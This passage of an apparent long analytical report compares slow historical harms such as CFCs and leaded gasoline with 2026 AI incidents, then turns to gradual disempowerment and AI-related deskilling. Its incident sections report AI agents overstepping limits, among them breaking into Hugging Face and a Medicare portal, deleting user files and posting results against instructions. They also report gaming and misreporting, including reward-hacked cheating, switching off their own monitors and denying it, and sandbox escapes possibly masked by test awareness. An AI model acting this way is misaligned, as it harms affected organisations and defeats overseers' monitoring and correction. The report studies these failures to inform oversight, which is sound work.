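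Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagrees. In testimony to the US Senate, Benedick (2005) said that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit their models and might have had a natural cause. The models predicted no worldwide ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. Benedick has reason to credit diplomacy, but the scientific papers of the time support this account. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues proposed in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986) that reactions on cloud particles were freeing chlorine that destroyed ozone, while Bowman (1986) argued that changing winds had contributed to the decline. When governments signed the treaty, research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would help settle the question.

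Bhartia and McPeters take a position between these two, writing that the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing but greatly helped the public and policy makers accept the phase-out. This seems the most plausible reading, because negotiators can leave evidence out of their arguments even when the voters and ministers they answer to have seen it in the newspaper. The New York Times printed a satellite image of the hole in November 1985, and many other publications followed.

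The order of events also helps show what effect the ozone hole had. The American ban on CFC spray cans came seven years before anyone reported a hole, so the first restriction didn't require an alarming event. The 1987 treaty, which required a 50 percent cut, came when people knew about the hole but not its cause. Governments agreed to stop production completely only after scientists had established the cause. The hole therefore probably did more to strengthen the controls than to start them, and much of its influence depended on establishing its cause, whereas the origin of COVID-19 was never established. However, substitutes were becoming available in the same years, so the hole doesn't fully explain the later tightening.

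The ozone hole developed gradually. Solomon and colleagues describe a smooth decline in spring ozone from about 1975. People came to see it as a single event when Farman's team published its record and NASA drew a map. Scientists now define the hole as the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone. This threshold divides a continuous quantity in two, much as recording whether a lake froze turns gradual warming into a yes-or-no record. Someone who carefully measures a gradual danger may therefore be able to create the alarming moment it lacks, provided there is a large change to show.

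### Other explanations for the speed

**Substitutes.** According to Dialogue Earth, the head of DuPont's CFC division said in 1988 that alternatives offered a "billion-pound market". But Benedick says, in a passage quoted by HuffPost, that negotiators set dates for replacing CFCs before the necessary technology existed. The political scientist Karen Litfin, cited by Dialogue Earth, compares this to the chicken and the egg, because companies had little reason to develop substitutes without regulation and governments hesitated to regulate without substitutes. The ban on spray cans helped to break this deadlock by starting with products that already had alternatives.

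Leaded gasoline also had a substitute, a blend with alcohol that Midgley had driven on in 1921. The response to CFCs may have been faster because DuPont could profit from replacing them. Anyone could distill alcohol, but replacing CFCs took chemical expertise that DuPont had and many smaller rivals lacked. An AI company that had to stop training stronger models would have no comparable replacement to sell, but a company ahead in safety might welcome a rule requiring every developer to meet its standard.

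Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments therefore had few companies to monitor, and one company's change of mind could matter a great deal. In September 1986, a year before the treaty, the American industry association accepted the idea of international limits. But an industry with few companies can also organize resistance more easily, as the makers of lead additives and cigarettes did for decades.

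**Trade rules.** The treaty banned members from trading in CFCs with outsiders, which gave each country a selfish reason to join, like a penalty in the threshold games. The ban helps explain why every country eventually joined, but not why the first group agreed, because trade restrictions only work once many countries are members.

People feared skin cancer and could easily imagine getting it. Like the cancers from asbestos, it would have taken decades to appear, so people were acting on a prediction. That makes the CFC case more encouraging than one in which they responded to visible victims. It probably also helped that they had to give up so little, since switching deodorants is much easier than quitting smoking.

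Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, credit a combination of scientists, consumer boycotts, public policy and technical innovation. They are probably right, but they do not say which of the four were necessary.

### A recovery that will take most of the century

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme review the ozone layer every four years. In their 2022 assessment, they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole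 formed. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, is due at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year can make the treaty seem to be working much better or much worse than it is. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying substances had stayed at their 2000 level.

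The treaty also let a slow problem develop by exempting feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak and that use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now leaks. Emissions are therefore roughly 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% leaked. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these emissions could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

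Governments can still close the gap, because the treaty lets them tighten its rules as the science changes. But they also need to know what is leaking. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, they discussed new monitoring stations for regions that have too few but did not agree on a decision, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

### Four slow harms compared

| | Leaded gasoline | Asbestos | Cigarettes | CFCs |
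|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Years | 20 to 40 years for cancers | Decades | About a decade for measured ozone loss, longer for cancers |
| Visibility | Hidden in any one child | Distinctive diseases, but late | Many smokers escape | None without instruments |
| Producers | A handful | Many mines and factories | A few large companies in most countries | Fewer than two dozen made most |
| Substitutes | Alcohol, by 1921 | Different ones for each use | Few that satisfied smokers | Immediate for spray cans, later for other uses |
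| Alarming event | Factory deaths in 1924 | None | None | Ozone hole in 1985 |
| Years from warning to control | About 50 | About 100 | About 20 | 4 to the US spray-can ban, 13 to the treaty |

CFCs show that slow, invisible harm is sometimes controlled without decades of delay. Leaded gasoline shows that an alarming event doesn't guarantee a fast response, because even after the factory deaths, the response took longer than it did for cigarettes, which had no such event. Those deaths drew investigators' attention to acute poisoning, whereas the ozone hole was an example of the damage Molina and Rowland had warned about, although it appeared in an unexpected place.

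Four cases are too few to show which cause mattered most. A feature that has no influence and is present in half of all cases still has a one-in-eight chance of setting CFCs apart from the other three, so anyone who tried sixteen such features would expect two to do so by chance. The four cases also cannot show how often societies control a slow harm in time, because people study CFCs as a famous success and the other three as famous failures.

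## What AI incidents have taught so far

The first restrictions on lead, asbestos, tobacco and CFCs came between four years and a century after the first warnings. AI incidents have moved much faster. Since July 2026 developers have also published dates for many of them, which show which steps between a failure and a timely correction have worked and which have failed.

### A correction inside one company

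The long-running model that OpenAI paused and repaired before its July 2026 report often kept trying when it met a restriction, and sometimes got around it. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the problem to OpenAI having trained the model not to give up.

OpenAI noticed the problem because it had given access to only a few people and was monitoring them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new tests, new monitoring and a change in training. Staff found that the model became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, so they trained it to remember them. The monitor reviews whole sessions because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would have approved. After these changes, OpenAI restored limited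 access, and on July 20 it reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

All five links of the chain held here, but the evidence that the repair worked is modest. OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and what they missed was minor. But OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to those same failures, so the replay provides little evidence about how well they catch new kinds. The weeks without a serious evasion are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI does not say how many sessions they covered. If they covered 1,000 sessions and the true rate of serious evasions was one in 330, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

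The new monitor can pause a session for the user to review, and the user may continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce needless interruptions. The hospital studies suggest that aiming for fewer interruptions is wise, although any such adjustment may let a real problem through.

The model posted a research result on a public website, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people working on the same problem had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Nobody was hurt and the loss was small, but withdrawing the post could not reverse the disclosure.

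### Seen in May, stopped in July

On the day that report came out, OpenAI's investigators connected odd activity in its own systems to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The culprits were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | In training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart |
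| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity knocks out an internal server; security staff rebuild it, which happens to erase the messages, and testing resumes |
| July 8 | Agents are exchanging messages again |
| July 10–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |

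People had noticed the failure about seven weeks before the alert, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know what it meant. Their first repair fixed the server but did not change the agents' behavior.

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Acting on what the team saw in late May would have gained about six weeks. In this case, OpenAI lost far more time because a warning did not reach the right people than because the tests were unmonitored.

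The investigation also found likely causes. The agents were working on 898 test problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the problems but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, so they looked for answers where they had no right to look. Attempts at complex cheating had also become more common during the training of the model mainly responsible, and training had reinforced them.

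Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio explaining that if the program that scores an agent's work misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes the agent more likely to cheat again. This makes an overlooked failure worse in AI than in most engineering. Surviving one launch, for example, did not make an O-ring more likely to erode on the next.

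OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and changed some of its practices in response. It paused one kind of training for its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring whenever models above a certain capability level use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By contrast, before *Columbia* was lost, NASA had put the burden of proof on those who suspected danger.

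People disagree about what the Hugging Face attack was a warning of. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Many security experts see a more ordinary failure and think basic precautions could have prevented many such incidents, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Anthropic also had escapes, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible.

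Some evidence supports the security experts. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that its customers' models get. But a mundane cause also makes a near miss sound like a disaster that did not happen, and people in laboratory studies became less careful when they saw near misses that way. Both readings can be right, since a company that makes minor operational mistakes will presumably make more of them with stronger models.

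### Ninety-two days to reach a prime minister

In June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails tabled in parliament:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the last event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | June 19 | |
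| OpenAI's security team has recorded it | By August 12 | At most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | September 10 | At least 29 |
| The prime minister's office knows | About September 19 | 9 |

OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. It then sent its message to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

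The whole process took about 92 days, and OpenAI accounted for 83 of them. The delay hardly matters for a breach that did little direct damage. But in the worked example of smooth growth in *Agreements Have a Clock*, capability completes the second half of its rise in about three months. With a similar delay, a government would hear about a failure from the middle of the rise only as the rise was ending.

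### Which failures came after the fix

By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini notes that most of them date from May or June, though they came to light after the July report. Because those cases happened before the corrections of July and August, they cannot show that the corrections failed. A few cases may have overlapped with the first repair, which was in place some weeks before July 20. However, that repair covered one model in internal use, while the Hugging Face agents were running in tests, and what OpenAI had learned in one part of the company had not yet reached another.

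Two cases from October are a better test. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that switched off alerts to the security team on October 3. Another, discovered on October 6, removed a monitor from a program and then denied it. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off.

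These cases are more worrying than their small consequences suggest, because most of the corrections since July depend on monitors. If an agent turns off a monitor just to finish a job, later misconduct is as hard to see as if the agent had turned it off to hide something.

OpenAI seems to be getting faster at noticing incidents, but whether it really is will be clear only in 2027. It published the two October cases within about two and a half weeks, whereas it didn't discover some of the June ones until August or September. This comparison is biased in OpenAI's favor, because a list published in October could not include an October incident that takes three months to discover.

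### Fewer escapes, and more suspicion of being tested

Anthropic has measured an improvement directly by putting its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and counting how often they used files or passwords from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The number of scenarios was known, so the twelvefold fall cannot come from a change in reporting, as a fall in recorded incidents could.

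It might come from the models recognizing a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the same were true in 1,000 of Anthropic's scenarios, and the model failed only when it didn't have this thought, all 31 failures would be among the other 40, a failure rate of 78% there.

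That is the worst case, and it combines figures from two different tests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, but one of them, Opus 5.5, did almost as well, so suspicion probably does not explain the whole improvement. Developers could narrow the uncertainty by publishing separate failure rates for runs in which a model mentions a test and runs in which it does not.

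### What a count of incidents can show

Databases of AI incidents don't record how much work AI systems do overall. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. The count rose 4.9-fold in six months. If people also gave agents five times as much work over those months, the rate of scheming did not rise. People also choose which transcripts to share, and may share more once the subject is in the news.

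The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles, with labels written by AI. The monitor classified an OpenAI model's deletion of users' files and databases in July 2026 as an "incident", because the deletion did real harm (OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026)). It labels events that have done no harm but plausibly could as "hazards". In OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), the "hazard" is a company's statement about its future products. A near miss would presumably get the same label as that statement, even though near misses can be much better evidence than a lack of crashes, as the chemical plant example showed.

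A database can still show that a kind of failure exists and that it occurs at more than one company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which agents from several major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases, with the power to run the models and examine their training data. This would provide a way to establish the cause, which NASA and the FAA had but AI developers often lack.

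Developers have largely determined which AI incidents get into the record. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language coding forum and made more than 15,000 edits to it. OpenAI had known for weeks but kept quiet because, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Earlier disclosures had shifted the baseline for what seemed worth reporting. Nobody can tell how common a fault is if companies leave out repeat cases, though these may be less interesting than the first.

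The embarrassment led OpenAI to adopt a better procedure. On September 16 it promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Any employee can propose a case and can appeal to senior leaders if overruled. But complex cases that involve other organizations follow a slower track, and the Medicare breach would probably have been one of them. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold any incident it chooses. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events. In aviation, by contrast, a neutral agency collects reports, which can be checked against radar.

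### Normalization of deviance in everyday use

Most people who take risks with AI agents never appear in an incident report, because nothing goes wrong. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Language models are unreliable and attackers can manipulate them, so programs should check a model's output before acting on it. Rehberger sees companies increasingly skipping these checks and mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security. The programmer Simon Willison takes up the argument in *2025: The year in LLMs*. Many coding agents ask for approval before almost every action. Many users, including Willison, turn this off because the agent is so much more useful without it, and each session that passes without trouble makes the next one feel safer.

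Users can also have a good reason to turn off an agent's permission requests. If an agent asks permission 200 times a day and 199 of the requests are harmless, a user who reads each one carefully gets little work done, and approving them all unread gives no protection. Turning the requests off may then reduce safety only slightly, especially if the agent works on a copy of the files. As with NASA's O-rings, the test is whether people relaxed the standard because they understood the risk or because nothing bad had happened yet. Giving an agent unrestricted access to a disposable computer passes this test, but giving it the same access to a company's only customer database does not, even if that has gone well many times.

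Rehberger and Willison argue from observation and do not measure how far the practice has spread. A company could measure this by recording, each quarter, what share of its agents' sessions can change important data without anyone's approval. If that share rose while the safeguards stayed the same, Rehberger and Willison would have a strong case.

### Which responses followed from incidents

Developers and governments did a great deal in 2026, but an action that comes after an incident need not have come from it.

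| Response | Date | Connection with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause on its own | February | None apparent: the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins came months later |
| OpenAI pauses some training and extends monitoring | July and August | Direct: Hugging Face |
| OpenAI adopts its disclosure procedure | September | Direct: the German forum |
| Six companies promise the White House internal safety teams and outside auditors | Accord in September, deadlines set in December | Unclear |
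| The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenas Anthropic and OpenAI | Confirmed in October | Partial: it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit embedded evaluators | October and November | Plausible, from the timing |
| Australia announces an AI safety regulator | November | Direct, but it was already planning to regulate AI |

Australia's response to OpenAI's Medicare breach is the best evidence that a minor failure can prompt a government to act. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese granted that the direct effects were minor but still called the breach "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. The government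 announced the plans within two months of learning of the breach. It helped that OpenAI had reported its own agent, so the cause was never in doubt.

The process began before the government knew about the portal breach, though. FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) shows that Albanese was already promising an AI office and an end to case-by-case regulation on July 15. The legislation is not due until 2027, and a review whose 18 recommendations the government accepted recommended only that it "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

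The American measures are at an earlier stage. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have until December 31 to form the teams and hire the auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord that set these dates is voluntary. The embedded evaluators are already at work, and they address a weakness that the incidents exposed. Anthropic has given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. An evaluator with similar access at OpenAI in late May might have told senior managers what one team had seen.

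In February, by contrast, Anthropic replaced its promise to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind with a policy that no longer commits it to stop alone. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. The first reason is the free-rider problem from the threshold games, and the second is why any promise to stop is weak when danger rises gradually.

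OpenAI's pause shows that an incident can make a company slow down without waiting for its rivals. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that in September the company said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But the pause applied to training, and releases continued. In late August OpenAI described its Astra model as upcoming, and by mid-October Astra was its flagship.

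## Measurements of growing dependence and small permanent losses

OpenAI could pause some of its training in July 2026 because few people outside the company relied on unfinished models. Withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and ministries use every day would be much harder.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a general form of this problem, now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. People can easily change a new technology, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built their equipment, skills and habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded gasoline fits this pattern. Refiners could still have chosen alcohol instead of lead in 1925, decades before scientists measured the effects of small doses of lead on children.

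Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised people who cannot foresee a technology's effects to prefer designs that are easy to correct, and to keep alternatives in use. Ratcheting dependence makes this advice hard to follow, because each step can look easy to correct.

Suppose the power grid's operators hand ten tasks to AI agents, one a year, and each handover saves $1 million a year. Taking a task back costs $1 million for retraining, plus $1 million for each task the agents still do, because staff must learn to coordinate with the agents on it. After the first handover, reversing it costs $1 million. After the tenth, reversing all ten costs $55 million (10 + 9 + … + 1). A manager who assumed that every handover would cost as much to reverse as the first would have expected $10 million. Economists advise people to place a value on waiting before an irreversible step, but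 none of these handovers looks irreversible.

### Institutions that need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labor, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. An economy in which people do most of the work and buying has to produce much of what they want.

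The process could begin when a company replaces staff with AI because its rivals are doing so. AI systems can work without rest, and a company can copy them far faster than it can train a person. Once people expect a job to disappear, employers and students stop investing in the skills for it, so human workers become less competitive before AI can fully replace them. As wages shrink relative to the economy, people have less money to spend and less power to strike.

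The state then collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from workers. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from people's work and spending. If it neglects its schools and people become 10% less productive, it loses $8 billion a year. If AI companies later supply $80 billion of the revenue, the same neglect costs it only $2 billion. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Automated police and armies would remove another constraint on the state, since human officers can refuse orders. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

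One objection is that people would notice and use the state to protect themselves, for instance by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then come to depend on a state that no longer depended on them, while AI companies used their growing wealth to influence it. This is a weakness, but it does not show that the remedy would fail. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil income, though it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its citizens still work and pay taxes.

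Another objection is that the economy, the state and culture keep one another in check. Kulveit and colleagues answer that their influence on one another can just as easily work against people, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. But courts and legislatures did eventually restrict tobacco, so the same example shows that checks can work, though these took decades.

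80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists further objections in an article also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem, the damage might stop well short of an existential catastrophe, there may be no good solution to work on, or a future run by AI might not be bad. On whether AI could help, Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems that obey their users will not be enough. An honest AI adviser could warn a company's board that automation was weakening everyone's position, but if the board alone held back from automating, the company would lose business to its rivals.

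The theory may also exaggerate how well institutions serve people now. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, they generally lost. The government needed citizens' labor throughout those years, so being needed does not guarantee influence, though it may still prevent much worse treatment.

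Kulveit and colleagues support their case with mechanisms and historical comparisons, and suggest measurements that could test it, such as AI's share of national output and of major corporate decisions. So far, researchers have measured how well people work after losing access to AI, which is closer to the start of the process.

### Doctors who stop using AI

Doctors look for precancerous growths called adenomas by examining the colon with a camera, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI after they had begun to use it (summarized in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it afterwards.

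Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, although with samples of this size its true size could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. But the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between them. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and The Hospitalist quotes the researchers' surprise that detection fell most in the clinics where it had been highest. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but it could also have happened because an unusually high rate is partly luck and tends to fall back. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as a signal that still needs confirmation.

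A Norwegian trial came closer to a direct test, because it took the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
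|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The less experienced group's apparent gain almost vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they were tested without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

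The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the data are also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but the doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could have hidden a loss. None of these studies established a loss and then tracked how quickly the skill returned.

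### People who are still learning

A beginner who uses AI may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor can lose, which some researchers call *never-skilling*. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from an Anthropic research program, tested this on 52 software developers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant, which would write all the code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

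The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. According to Anthropic, the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to supervise an AI agent. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Four developers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The developers chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would know a year later.

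Other experiments give conflicting results on whether AI harms learning at all. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, they solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for people who had never had help. But AI may have helped weaker participants pass the screening for basic ability. When Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment, the gap shrank to 6 points, and the AI group no longer gave up significantly more often. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no sign of harm right after people lost access to AI, and a modest benefit for the less educated.

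In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found that students who had studied an unfamiliar topic with AI did better on a test without it and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The AI's design also affects the result. In *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), Riva, La Rocca and colleagues describe a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted AI raised marks in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered them by 17% in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

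Longer-term studies are fewer and mostly less favorable. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites a randomized study of 120 people in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese students, whose homework marks rose and exam marks fell after they took up AI. The students chose whether to use it, so the cause is less certain. Fan concludes that no study yet supports a claim about a whole population in either direction.

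Results from workplaces are more encouraging, at least for experienced staff. Riva and colleagues report an experiment with 133 patent lawyers, some of whom used an AI drafting tool. After three months, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better on a task without AI than those who had not, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour and kept part of that improvement when the system went down. People who already understand their work may be able to learn from AI by watching it.

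Most of these experiments used chatbots that answered questions. Riva and colleagues expect agents that carry out whole tasks to widen the gap between what people can do with and without AI, because a person who only receives the finished work gets even less practice.

### What people could get back

A decline in unaided performance could mean that people need a few weeks of practice, or that nobody is left to teach them. These losses differ greatly in how hard they are to reverse:

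| Loss | What recovery would take | Evidence that AI has caused it |
|---|---|---|
| A skill that practice restores | Weeks or months of unaided work | Mixed: a decline in Poland, no significant lasting change in Norway |
| Trained staff and the routes by which beginners become experts | Years of hiring and teaching | Early signs in hiring, but no demonstrated shortage of experts |
| An option that is gone for good | Recovery is impossible or unacceptably costly | Not shown for any whole society |

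The early signs in hiring come from studies cited by Fan, in which companies that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. They may have had other reasons, and could start hiring again. But rebuilding a profession can take longer than shrinking it. Suppose a grid company has 300 engineers, 10 of whom retire each year, and stops hiring for ten years because AI agents do the junior work. It then has 200 engineers. If it can train 20 recruits a year, half of them only replace people who retire, so it needs ten years to get back to 300. If training takes five years, the last recruits qualify 15 years after hiring resumes. The remaining engineers could have passed every test of individual skill throughout the hiring freeze.

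Permanent losses are central to the worried view but have the least evidence. No study shows that citizens have irreversibly lost influence over a state because of AI. A smaller permanent loss is probably common, though, because employers who introduce AI without first testing their staff can't go back and collect the kind of baseline that the Polish researchers had.

### How Europe gave up most Russian gas

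Societies can reverse a deep dependence, as Europe did with Russian natural gas. The trade had grown over about half a century through pipelines and long contracts, and in 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's imported gas. One warning came in January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off gas to much of southeastern Europe for about two weeks. The EU then required its members to make most cross-border pipelines work in both directions. Lithuania, which had bought all its gas from Russia, opened a terminal for importing gas by ship in 2014. Germany built no such terminal, and Russia's share of its gas imports grew to about 55%.

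After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut most of its pipeline gas deliveries to Europe, Germany opened its first liquefied natural gas terminal within ten months of deciding to build one. By 2023 the EU was getting only about 15% of its imported gas from Russia. The Brussels research institute Bruegel counted more than €500 billion set aside by EU governments to protect households and companies from high energy prices, although prices had begun to rise before the invasion. Factories that used a lot of gas cut production, and Europe came to rely more heavily on American gas.

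The partial failure of 2009 led to pipelines that later made it easier for Europe to end its dependence on Russian gas, though the dependence continued at the time. Europe could also replace Russian gas with gas from elsewhere, which burns in the same boilers. A company can similarly switch from one AI developer to another, but it still depends on AI. To do without AI, it would need people who could do the work, and a country can't train a generation of engineers in ten months.

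### Partial failures when switching off is expensive

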